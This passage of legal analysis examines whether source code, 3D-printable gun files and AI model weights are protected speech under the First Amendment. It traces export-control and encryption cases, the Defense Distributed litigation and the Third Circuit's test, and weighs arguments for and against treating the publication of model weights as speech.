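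Bernstein's lawsuit continued, although Rozenshtein writes that the State Department then settled with him. In his 2002 *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Bernstein challenged the revised rules, arguing, among other things, that they did not require any specific intent to aid a crime. Olson had noticed the same gap in his own bank robbery comparison. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it had no plan to enforce the rules against Bernstein's work, but she told him he could return to court if it threatened to.

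### Junger and intermediate scrutiny

The only appeals court ruling from the encryption disputes that is still in force came from Ohio. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to publish encryption programs he used in a course on computers and the law. Commerce officials told him that he needed a licence to export the software but not his printed textbook. The trial judge ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that encryption software is no different from encryption hardware.

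The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it called an "expressive means" by which programmers share ideas about their work. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. Because code also makes computers perform tasks, the court called for intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rules would reduce them.

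The court never applied that test. The January 2000 changes came out while the appeal was pending, so the judges sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge. The *Bernstein* panel had found the encryption controls unconstitutional, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion, so no appeals ruling still in force settles whether the controls were constitutional. *Junger* is firm authority that the First Amendment covers source code, at least in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but it is closer to guidance on how much protection code receives.

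The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected that the court's reasoning would extend First Amendment protection to everything, since the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand one over and the best way to teach bank robbery is to rob a bank. Kerr is right about the court's wording, but the result is easier to defend, because programmers write source code for one another to read, while nobody makes padlocks to communicate. Later courts have disagreed about how the First Amendment applies to other kinds of code. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause 2026), the Third Circuit held that it does not cover purely functional code.

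The encryption cases establish less than "code is speech", the phrase the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) uses to sum them up. Bernstein's victory on appeal no longer stands, Karn lost, and the surviving decision concerns source code. The EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, cited the cases in 2026 against export controls on two AI models.

### Sending data to a chosen recipient

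Courts have been much less sympathetic to people who send technical data privately to someone abroad. George Posey sold data on military and commercial aircraft, and prosecutors charged him under the arms export law and the sanctions against apartheid South Africa. He argued that anyone could get the same data from the government under the Freedom of Information Act. The Ninth Circuit upheld his convictions. Norris (1989), in *United States of America v. George Macarthur Posey, III*, relied on *Edler* and reasoned that data which is harmless at home may be dangerous abroad, and that the government should not have to remove data from public libraries before it can control its export.

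Chi Mak, an engineer at a defence contractor in California, worked on quiet propulsion for submarines. Federal agents arrested him in 2005, as his brother was about to fly to China with an encrypted disk. The government's case involved three documents that the State Department had classified as technical data. The *Government's Notice of Motion and Motion in Limine* (2007) asked the judge to bar Mak from disputing that classification before the jury. Mak received a prison sentence of more than 24 years.

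In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected Chi Mak's First Amendment claim. It held that the arms export rules were content-neutral because Congress wrote them to protect national security, not out of disagreement with any message. The rules also served an important interest and did not cover information in the public domain. The court later decided a similar case against Noshir Gowadia, who had sent China data on the design of the B-2 stealth bomber.

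Academics have gone to prison too. John Reece Roth, a retired plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to research on Air Force drones and took some of the data on a trip to China. The Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction in 2011, although his appeal mainly concerned what he knew and whether the data was covered by export controls.

Private transfers get less First Amendment protection than publication, largely because the sender has picked the recipient. A court can treat advice under a contract as part of a deal that the government may regulate, and it can ask what the sender knew about the recipient's plans. Someone who publishes has usually made no deal and may never learn who read the work. Publication also reaches readers in the United States, who have a constitutional right to receive information from other Americans. Olson noted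 that foreign arms makers generally have no such right. As Fletcher pointed out about Bernstein, nobody can post a file openly for Americans only, so a rule against "exporting" it online also stops the author from posting it for readers at home.

It is odd from a security standpoint that an American may go to prison for sending a file to one Chinese company, yet has a much stronger defence for publishing it to the whole world. For model weights, open release is more dangerous because nobody can recall the copies. A government defending an AI agreement would stress this danger, and a judge who accepted that weights are mainly a tool might well agree. The oddity is harder to avoid for research papers, because the First Amendment protects open discussion.

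An AI agreement would therefore be easiest to defend if it restricted sales of weights or secret training methods to particular foreign buyers. A laboratory that sold its weights to a company abroad would be in a similar position to Edler. But the imagined agreement is aimed at open release, where the government's precedents are weakest.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the published exclusion

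The United States already limits exports of software and technology under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which governments set up in 1996 to coordinate export controls after the Cold War. About 40 countries take part, including Russia and India but not China. They agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of sensitive civilian goods, software and technology. The arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and each government decides under its own law whether to license an export.

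A dispute over hacking tools shows how loosely an export control agreement can bind its members. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control certain products connected with "intrusion software", which secretly gets into computers. When the Commerce Department proposed an American rule in 2015, security researchers protested that it would stop them from telling foreign colleagues about software flaws. The United States renegotiated with the other members and by 2017 had obtained exemptions for that kind of work. It issued its own rule in 2021, eight years after the agreement. Treaty partners who feared a dangerous AI model would be unlikely to wait that long.

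The Wassenaar Arrangement does not control basic scientific research, or technology and software "in the public domain", meaning material made available without restrictions on its further spread. The imagined AI agreement would ban what the arrangement exempts, even though the arrangement is the existing commitment that most resembles it.

The matching American rule is the published exclusion, section 734.7 of the Commerce regulations. It takes most unclassified technology and software outside the regulations once the public can get it without restriction, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It also protects an author who sends a manuscript to a foreign journal or co-author intending to publish it. The author does not need permission first, because posting the material takes it outside the rules. A January 2025 Commerce rule on exports of model weights,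 which the department abandoned that May, also did not cover published weights.

The State Department's arms export rules exempt information in the public domain, but the department has maintained that people need approval before making controlled technical data public. In 2015 it proposed stating this requirement explicitly in the rules, but it never adopted the change.

### Whether the Constitution requires the exclusion

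The Commerce Department could try to carry out an AI agreement by amending the exclusion so that it no longer covers the weights of large models or papers on how to train them. Whether it may do so depends partly on whether the material is already public.

Deputy Assistant Attorney General Larry Simms wrote in a footnote to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) that his office could not imagine the Constitution ever allowing the government to restrict exports of information that is already public. He was discussing information that a federal agency had released, but his reasoning does not depend on who released it.

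Five years later *Posey* rejected nearly the same argument, and *Posey* binds the federal courts in California. The two can be partly reconciled. Posey's customers got documents that a foreigner would otherwise have had to request from an American agency, so stopping the sale may have made some difference. But there is almost no effect in stopping an American from emailing a file that anyone can download in seconds, and a rule that achieves nothing should fail even intermediate scrutiny. Even so, the laboratory cannot safely assume that the First Amendment fully protects the export of public information.

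No binding decision settles whether the government must let people publish new material without a licence. For research papers, it probably must in nearly all cases. A licence requirement would be a prior restraint on scientific speech, and Olson advised against it in two 1981 memoranda, except in cases of grave harm. Even in the encryption disputes, the government gave up its claim over Bernstein's paper and let Karn's and Junger's books be exported without a licence. Karn's lawyers complained that officials described this as a favour while still claiming the power to stop printed code. In 1996 Commerce also reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer, but it never tested that power in court.

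The government has treated the exclusion for published software as a policy it may change. It kept controls on published encryption software from 1996, although the Wassenaar exemption for public-domain software allowed it to lift them. It relented in 2000, when no appeals ruling on the matter was in force. Because the exclusion is a regulation, Commerce can amend it without Congress, and the 2018 statute exempts the department from the usual duty to consult the public first. In 2020, Commerce amended the exclusion so that it no longer covers files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer to make a gun.

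## The 3D-printed gun files and the split over when code is speech

The Commerce Department's 2020 rule on gun files grew out of a dispute over a plastic pistol. Defense Distributed, a Texas company led by Cody Wilson, publishes computer files for making guns at home. In May 2013 it posted the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that people can make almost entirely on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the company to take down those files and nine other sets until officials had decided whether the arms export rules covered them. The department considered posting a file on an open website an export because foreigners could download it. The company complied, but copies had already reached file-sharing sites. It then waited about two years for a decision.

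Unlike Edler and Chi Mak, Defense Distributed had no foreign customer. It wanted to publish its files to everyone, and the Justice Department's own lawyers had doubted that the government could require a licence for that. But the files were less like a lecture than Bernstein's encryption code was, since many people who download a gun file presumably want to make the gun.

### Five years without an answer

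In May 2015 the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let them publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016).

A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction normally considers who is likely to win the case, the harm to each side, and the public interest. The majority relied only on the harms and the public interest, and declined to assess the First Amendment claim. It reasoned that if the company had to wait and later won, it could publish then, but files published now would stay online more or less forever even if the company lost, on foreign websites that no American court could reach.

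Judge Warren had compared the two possible mistakes similarly in the hydrogen bomb case, but he at least tried to apply Justice Stewart's test. The Fifth Circuit majority did not hold the government to any particular standard of proof. The majority's point about permanence applies to everything on the internet, so its argument depends on how dangerous the files are, and it largely accepted the government's word on that.

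Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought Congress had not meant the word "export" to include posting a file on an American website. She also considered the rules content-based and a prior restraint without the safeguards the Supreme Court requires of licensing schemes. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a 2026 article in a University of Richmond law journal, leaves open whether the majority's silence on such concerns "reflected restraint or avoidance". The full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in January 2018.

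The decision is weak precedent on whether code is speech, because the majority did not discuss that question. It matters more as a practical example, since the government kept the company from posting its files for five years without any court ruling on the constitutional claim. An AI laboratory that asked to post its weights while its lawsuit continued would face the same argument that publication is permanent, and its model would be obsolete after five years.

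### The settlement and the states

The Trump administration settled the case in June 2018. It agreed to change the export rules, gave the company permission to publish in the meantime, and paid nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. It did not concede that the First Amendment required any of this.

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle to stop the change, and more states joined them. The federal government was now defending publication, and the Department of Justice's *Federal Defendants' Brief in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) asked the court to deny the states' motion. Judge Robert Lasnik sided with the states that August. He thought they would probably succeed on procedural grounds, because the State Department had not notified Congress or explained its change of position. He acknowledged the burden on the company's speech but found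 it "dwarfed" by the likely harm to the states. His order covered posting the files online, so the company started mailing them to American customers on USB drives.

The 2020 rules moved most civilian guns from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, with a licence requirement for posting printer-ready files online. The states challenged the rules as too weak, and Lasnik blocked the change for gun files. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit threw out his order, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. That ruling concerned administrative procedure claims. A publisher with a First Amendment claim would be in a better position, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

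### New Jersey's law

New Jersey also acted on its own in July 2018, when its attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing printable gun files for use by the state's residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers "digital instructions", meaning computer-aided design files or other code stored and displayed as a digital model, that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. A separate clause bans unlicensed people from printing the guns.

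Distribution includes publishing, displaying and sharing, with or without payment, and the offence carries five to ten years in prison. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) recounts that at the signing ceremony the attorney general named Wilson and his supporters and warned, "we will come after you". These remarks could help the company show that the state was targeting a particular speaker, if a court ever reached that question.

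For years the two sides mostly argued about where to hold the case. In 2021 a Texas judge transferred the company's claims against New Jersey to a federal court in that state. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that the transfer was unlawful, but by then it could only order the Texas judge to ask for the case back. The New Jersey court refused three times. In 2023 it dismissed the First Amendment claim because the company had not said enough about its files, and invited the company to file a more detailed complaint. The company declined and appealed to the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware.

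### The Third Circuit's test

On 12 February 2026 a three-judge panel ruled for New Jersey. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that courts cannot assume it does, because code is inherently functional. Anyone claiming protection must show that "the particular use of the code burdened" by the law communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent", so the government does not have to justify restricting such code under strict or intermediate scrutiny.

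Krause told judges to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it;
- who is communicating with whom, for example a programmer with another person, or a person with a machine;
- the purpose of the code, which may be to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what, if anything, the code communicates.

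She did not say how much each factor counts or what happens when they conflict. This is a problem under a criminal statute because publishers must guess how a judge will weigh the factors and could go to prison if they guess wrong.

To show why code needs this kind of inquiry, Krause adopted Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach bank robbery but is still not speech. She added that laws against spreading ransomware do not violate the Constitution just because ransomware is written in code. The ransomware example is better, because robbing a bank is more like running a program than publishing it. A bank robber does the harm in the act of teaching, but a person who posts a gun file has not made a gun, and New Jersey separately punishes printing one.

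Krause also compared code to aeronautical charts. She relied on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which mushroom hunters became seriously ill after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms and sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher and distinguished the book, which it called "pure thought and expression", from a chart, which it compared to a compass.

The chart comparison is partly apt for files that people use without reading. But *Winter* was a product liability case about who should pay when information is wrong, whereas New Jersey bans gun files because they work. A court could reasonably let an injured pilot sue over a defective chart and still be troubled by a law that made it a crime to publish an accurate one.

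### Is information speech?

The company argued more simply that its files are information and information is speech. It relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs each doctor prescribed. Drug companies used the records to plan their sales pitches. The Court wrote that, for First Amendment purposes, "the creation and dissemination of information are speech".

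Krause treated that sentence as a non-binding remark. On her reading, the Court assumed that the records might be a "mere commodity" and struck down the law anyway, because Vermont was trying to suppress marketing it disagreed with. She also gave a narrow reading to *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected people who disclosed an illegally recorded phone call between union negotiators. Krause emphasised that the call concerned a public issue, and that the people who passed on the recording did so to let others know what the negotiators had said.

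Krause's reading of *Sorrell* is defensible, because the Court said it did not need to decide whether the records were speech. But the Court also described Vermont as asking for an exception to "the rule that information is speech", which suggests that it considered the rule settled and only the exception open. Krause in effect reversed this for code by making the publisher prove that the rule applies.

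The burden of proof is probably the most important part of Krause's opinion. She cited *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), a case about demonstrators who wanted to sleep in a park near the White House. The Supreme Court said there that people who claim to express themselves through conduct must prove that the conduct is expressive. Someone who publishes a book doesn't have to prove this first, so Krause was treating code more like conduct than like a book. That seems right for a file that nobody reads, but it is harder to justify for source code, which programmers write partly for one another.

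### What the company failed to plead

The panel did not decide whether the gun files are speech. It affirmed the dismissal because the complaint contained too few facts for the panel to apply the test, and Krause identified two gaps in it.

One problem was that the company had not explained which of its files the New Jersey law covered. Its collection included plain text files about federal gun laws, which the law clearly does not cover because they cannot be used to program a printer. It also included "files concerning" the Liberator, which, as far as the judges could tell, might have been a history of the pistol.

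The complaint also said too little about what the files expressed. It distinguished design files from manufacturing files, which are ready to load into a printer, but it listed half a dozen technical formats without saying which type each was, how people used them or what they conveyed. The company said that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and Krause rejected this as a bare conclusion. She acknowledged that such files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, and left that problem for another case.

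Wilson called the ruling "a purposeful evasion of the question", Courthouse News reported. He has a point, because the complaint did include some facts about how the files work, including that they do not run by themselves and that a printer needs other software to use them. But the company turned down a chance to fix most of the gaps by describing a few files in detail. It had argued in the trial court that all computer code is protected, and it seems to have wanted a ruling on that broad claim.

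Supporters of the law have also overstated their victory. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* suggests that the court approved the statute. Everytown, a gun control group, had filed a brief supporting New Jersey. The court found only that this complaint did not establish a constitutional barrier. A designer who could show that engineers study and discuss a particular file might still win First Amendment coverage for it.

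### DVD decryption and the intended audience

Krause had three earlier appeals court opinions to draw on. *Bernstein* and *Junger* were the encryption cases, and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) came from the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only approved players can play them. In 1999 Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the source code and object code of DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eight studios sued him under a 1998 copyright statute that bans trafficking in tools for defeating such protections, and the trial judge ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to it.

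The Second Circuit's treatment of code depends on whom the programmer is addressing. As Krause summarises the opinion, instructions to a computer are never protected, and protection for a program's message to an ordinary user depends on whether it engages the user's mind or just sets off a mechanical process. The court took the rule for users from *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which concerned software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures and was meant for people who would obey it without thinking. Code that another programmer can read and learn from is presumptively covered, including object code, because some programmers can read it.

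The court therefore agreed with Corley that the First Amendment covered DeCSS, but it ruled against him. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the statute restricted DeCSS for its ability to decrypt DVDs, not for the information it conveyed to programmers. It upheld the order even though the order also stopped Corley from showing the code to people who only wanted to read it. This may be the most useful of the code cases for a government defending an AI agreement, because the court applied the First Amendment and still allowed a ban on publishing a file to the public based on what the file could do.

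### One file under three approaches

Suppose an engineer posts a design file for a printable pistol, and the file is useful both to people who study gun designs and to people who want a pistol.

In the Sixth Circuit, which decided *Junger*, the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court considers what the code can do only later, when it decides whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. If the court treated a gun design as source code, the engineer would probably get intermediate scrutiny without having to prove how anyone uses the file. The court might not treat it that way, since *Junger* was about ideas on computer programming.

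A judge following *Corley* would ask who receives the file. Other engineers can examine and change the design, so the First Amendment probably covers the file as a message to them. Someone who only prints it is closer to the customers in *Vartuli*. Because a public website reaches both groups, and the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment covered DeCSS in the same situation, the engineer would probably get intermediate scrutiny there too.

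In the Third Circuit, the engineer would have to show that the law burdens an expressive use of this particular file. Evidence that engineers discuss the file, or that it illustrates a new design idea, would help. If most people only print it, the judge would have to decide whether a minority of readers is enough, a question Krause left open. If the engineer could not show an expressive use, New Jersey would win without having to justify the ban.

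The approaches differ most for files that people mainly run and occasionally read. They would often agree about source code in a published article, and about a virus that its author sends secretly to victims.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

In August 2026 the company and the Second Amendment Foundation asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They raised the dispute over Texas and New Jersey first, then asked whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more".

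Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function at the wrong stage. Threats and incitement also have practical effects, but the Supreme Court treats them as speech and then asks when the government may punish them. The company wants courts to follow the same order for code. It warns that plaintiffs with unfamiliar technology will otherwise need something like expert evidence just to start a lawsuit. It also points out that the Supreme Court has extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games without requiring such proof.

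The petition emphasises, as evidence of a split, that the Third Circuit expressly rejected *Junger*'s rule on coverage. Krause had criticised the rule's comparison of code to a musical score, reasoning that a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make something happen. The petition also cites *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), in which the D.C. Circuit wrote that every appeals court to address the issue agreed that writing code is protected speech. But the government had conceded coverage in that case, so the court did not decide the question. *CTRLPew v. Chiu* is a more telling example. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal court in Florida adopted its factors and refused temporary relief because the plaintiff had not pleaded enough facts to apply them.

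New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response on 24 September, which usually means that at least one Justice was interested. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December, that was the latest entry, and the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

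The Third Circuit's opinion supplies the best reasons for the Supreme Court to refuse the case. Krause wrote that she was joining the other appeals courts in holding that code can be covered by the First Amendment, and neither *Junger* nor *Corley* involved gun designs. The company's question also assumes that its code is "communicative", which the panel found it had not shown. The most serious obstacle is that the company has not explained how New Jersey's law applies to its files, so it might lose even if the Justices adopted *Junger*.

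The courts still disagree. A plaintiff with the same source code would have to prove expressive use in federal court in Philadelphia but not in Cincinnati, and that difference could decide whether the government has to defend its law.

### What each outcome would change

The Supreme Court denies the great majority of petitions. If it denies this one, the Third Circuit's test will remain binding only in that circuit's states, though courts elsewhere could adopt it. Judges in California, where the imagined AI laboratory is, would be free to choose among the approaches because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*. The company could not bring the same claim against New Jersey again, but another publisher could bring it with a better complaint.

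The Justices might agree to decide only where the case belongs. If the company won on that question, the claims would probably return to Texas, and the Third Circuit's ruling on code would lose most of its authority. The Fifth Circuit would then probably have to rule on the code issue, which it avoided in 2016.

If the Court took the question about code and sided with the company, governments across the country would have to justify restrictions on code that communicates something to people. New Jersey's law could still survive, because lower courts would have to decide whether it is content-based, whether it is a prior restraint and whether the state's reasons are sufficient. The Third Circuit considered none of these questions. Corley's defeat shows that a publisher can persuade a court that the First Amendment covers its code and still have to take the file down.

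A victory for New Jersey on the same question would put the burden of proof on publishers nationwide, including anyone releasing model weights. *Junger* would no longer be good law on whether the First Amendment covers code, and a government restricting a file that people mostly run would have a fair chance of winning before offering any evidence of danger. The outcome would matter much less for research papers, because none of these courts has suggested that an article explaining how something works must pass a test for code.

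## Whether releasing model weights is protected speech

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than an encryption program or a gun design, because nobody writes them and nobody can read them. Suppose a laboratory posts a file of several hundred billion weights for anyone to download, along with the short program that runs the model and a paper on how the laboratory trained it. Federal officials order the laboratory to remove the weights but allow it to keep the program and the paper online.

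### Instructions for a machine

In early 2024 a Commerce Department agency asked the public about the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others (2024) replied with a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. Most of the letter concerns the economic and scientific value of openness. Its constitutional argument is confined to one footnote, where the signers warned that courts "may find" that export controls on publishing weights implicate the First Amendment. They relied on *Junger* and the withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein*, which both concerned source code, and did not explain why weights should be treated the same way.

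Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, answered ten days later that they should not. He argued that people use source code and papers to share ideas, but use weights to make a computer perform inference, which means applying a trained model to a new input. He printed the source code for a tiny model beside a list of its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer would get nothing from the numbers. In his view, code counts as speech only where its expressive function outweighs its practical one. He accepted that the line is not clear, but he thought weights fell "comfortably" on the non-speech side.

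Early in his article, Rozenshtein wrote that weights function "solely" as instructions to a machine, but he later wrote that they do so "primarily". One researcher who studies weights for another purpose is enough to refute the first claim. The second is much easier to defend, but a court that adopted it would have to decide how much expressive use is enough for First Amendment protection.

Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion in the conference presentation *Securing the Weights*, describing the release of weights as conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that could be stolen. This shows little about whether weights are speech, since an unpublished novel can also be worth stealing. Their distinction between weights and outputs is more persuasive, because the public could have a right to read a model's outputs without having a right to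 the file that produced them.

Mark and Scher compare AI software to a skyscraper, which has decorative features that express something and lift shafts that do not. The comparison works best if the training code is likened to the architect's plans and the weights to the finished building. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also consider the components of AI systems separately, and use the term "differential openness" because a developer can release one component and withhold another.

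Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. First, restricting weights may stop people from using a model, which could violate the users' own rights. Second, someone might post weights mainly to make a point, such as opposition to AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government would win if its rule passed what amounts to intermediate scrutiny. A laboratory that posted its weights with a manifesto against the agreement would probably lose under that test, as David O'Brien did in 1968 after burning his draft card.

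### What researchers learn from the file

The laboratory's lawyers would stress that many people who download weights are scientists. The joint letter cites research by Casper and colleagues, who found that auditors with access to a model's weights can attack it more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it. Other researchers modify the weights, post the new version and publish a paper about the change. Scientists in many fields share data that nobody reads line by line, and most judges would see a licence requirement for publishing a genome as a restriction on science.

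Rozenshtein anticipated this argument. He agreed that the raw output of a seismograph or a DNA sequencer is as hard to read as model weights, but he replied that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe something in the world. He is probably right about most downloads, but some scientific data can also be used in both ways. A virus's genome describes the virus to a biologist, and it is close to a set of instructions for someone with the equipment to make DNA.

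Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, weakens the claim that weights convey nothing to people. Rozenshtein wrote that nobody can understand a model without running it or using "sophisticated computational analysis", and interpretability researchers do that analysis. In a later article with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, he acknowledged that experts had begun to interpret a medium-sized model, although it took them months and a lot of computing. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a pattern inside one model that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

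But finding meaning in something does not make it speech. Climate scientists learn a lot from ice cores, which are not speech. The First Amendment concerns communication, and no one at Anthropic put the bridge pattern in the model to communicate anything. Much of this research also involves running the model and recording its internal activity, which fits Rozenshtein's account. The paper that reports the finding is clearly speech, but it is separate from the weights.

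A better plaintiff would be a researcher who trains a small model to show how models store facts, then posts the weights so that others can check the result. The weights would be part of a scientific exchange, much as Bernstein's code was. But a ban that applied only above a high computation threshold would not cover the small model, so the researcher would have nothing to challenge. The laboratory with the very large model would have to find scientists willing to testify under oath that they need that particular model.

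Progress in interpretability could also help the government. If researchers could reliably find and remove information about dangerous pathogens from a model, Congress could require its removal instead of banning the model's release. Such a rule would restrict much less, but it would be more obviously aimed at content.

### The laboratory as an editor

The laboratory could also argue that its own choices make the model expressive. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could moderate users' posts. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also explained that a platform creates an expressive product of its own when it selects and arranges other people's posts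 in a feed. That explanation was not strictly necessary to the ruling, but a majority joined it to guide the lower courts.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) applies this reasoning to language models. A laboratory chooses which texts to train on and how much each should count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Paradis argues that if the texts are speech and choosing them is expressive, turning them into weights should not remove the protection. He limits the argument to language models and leaves aside models for protein folding or Go.

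Paradis also distinguishes weights from algorithms. An algorithm tells a computer what to do, and courts often give instructions less protection, whereas weights are data the algorithm operates on. He would therefore protect weights more strongly than much source code, the reverse of Rozenshtein's ranking. The technical distinction is correct but proves less than he suggests, because being data does not make weights less functional. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and similar from one model to the next, so most of what a particular model can do depends on its weights.

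In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) emphasises the training that follows the first stage. Laboratories decide how a model should behave, which requests it should refuse and what principles it should follow, and they train it accordingly. This is the stronger part of the editorial argument, because at this point employees deliberately decide what the model will say.

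A social media feed, however, shows readers the posts that the platform selected, whereas a person who downloads weights sees none of the training text and could not recover most of it. In a passage reprinted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kagan suggested that a private messaging service might involve too little editorial choice to create an expressive product. A laboratory that trained on nearly everything it could collect might face the same objection. Barthold answers with *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade even though they had let almost anyone march.

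Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a different doubt in her *Moody* concurrence. She asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful. Judge Anne Conway relied on that question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit that a mother brought after her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot, took his own life. Conway declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's words as speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Barthold thinks she ignored the human decisions behind a chatbot and the people who read what it writes.

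### The people who want to use the model

Readers have First Amendment rights of their own. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a federal law that let the Post Office hold back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont objected to having to send the card to get his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his rights as a reader, and it did not need to decide whether the publisher in China had First Amendment rights. Barthold argues that Americans likewise have a right to receive what a language model writes, whether or not the model counts as a speaker.

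This is a good argument about outputs, but Lamont could read his magazine as soon as it arrived, while someone who downloads weights has to run them first. The video-game comparison partly addresses this difference. Nobody can read a game's object code, and Rozenshtein does not regard that code as speech, but he accepts that the government could not ban the game's sale, because players would lose what it expresses. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors and held that games communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. Paradis makes a similar point about the etched surface of a CD-ROM. A file therefore does not fall outside the First Amendment merely because people cannot read it.

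Rozenshtein replies that most people use models that run on a company's computers, so they do not need the weights. This is the weakest part of his case. A court would not let the government ban copies of a game because players could stream it instead. Lamont could have received his magazine by returning a card, but the Court still ruled for him. Someone who uses a model remotely depends on a company that can record every question, change the model or withdraw it. Barthold cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home, and argues that people should be able to use a language model in the same privacy. He admits that *Stanley* is partly about the home and not only information.

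The Supreme Court considered a similar argument about alternatives in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), after the government refused to let a Belgian Marxist enter the country to speak to American academics. The government argued that they could read his books and listen to recordings. The Court was reluctant to hold that these alternatives removed the academics' interest in hearing him in person, but it upheld the refusal anyway. A court would probably treat remote access the same way in the laboratory's case, as a reason to consider the burden on users smaller but not to ignore it.

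The game comparison is also limited because every copy of a game contains the characters and story its designers made, whereas a model may write a sonnet for one person and working malware for the next. If its owner connects it to other software, the model can also carry out the attack. EFF argued in 2026 that freedom of expression requires access to tools like language models, but it conceded that the cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. EFF was objecting to export controls on two models that Anthropic offered only remotely, so its statement supports a right to use a model more directly than a right to download one.

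A court could accept the users' argument without deciding that weights are speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newsprint and ink, though neither is speech, because the tax singled out the press. The users' argument is probably the laboratory's strongest, since it depends on what people do with the model rather than on what they could learn from reading the weights.

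### The file under the Third Circuit's factors

Under the test from the gun-file case, the laboratory would have to show that the order burdens an expressive use of its file. The first of Krause's five considerations, the technical nature of the code, favours the government. Weights are neither source code nor object code. Object code begins as text that a programmer wrote, while an automated training process produces weights. The laboratory could call its file scientific data instead, but a judge looking for human-readable content will not find any.

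Some uses of model weights look more like speech than others. A user loads the file into a program and never looks at it again, as with the file for a printable gun, but may then spend hours typing questions and reading the answers. Unlike the trading customers in *Vartuli*, someone who reads a model's essay is free to disagree with it. Other users have the model write and run software with little supervision, which looks purely functional.

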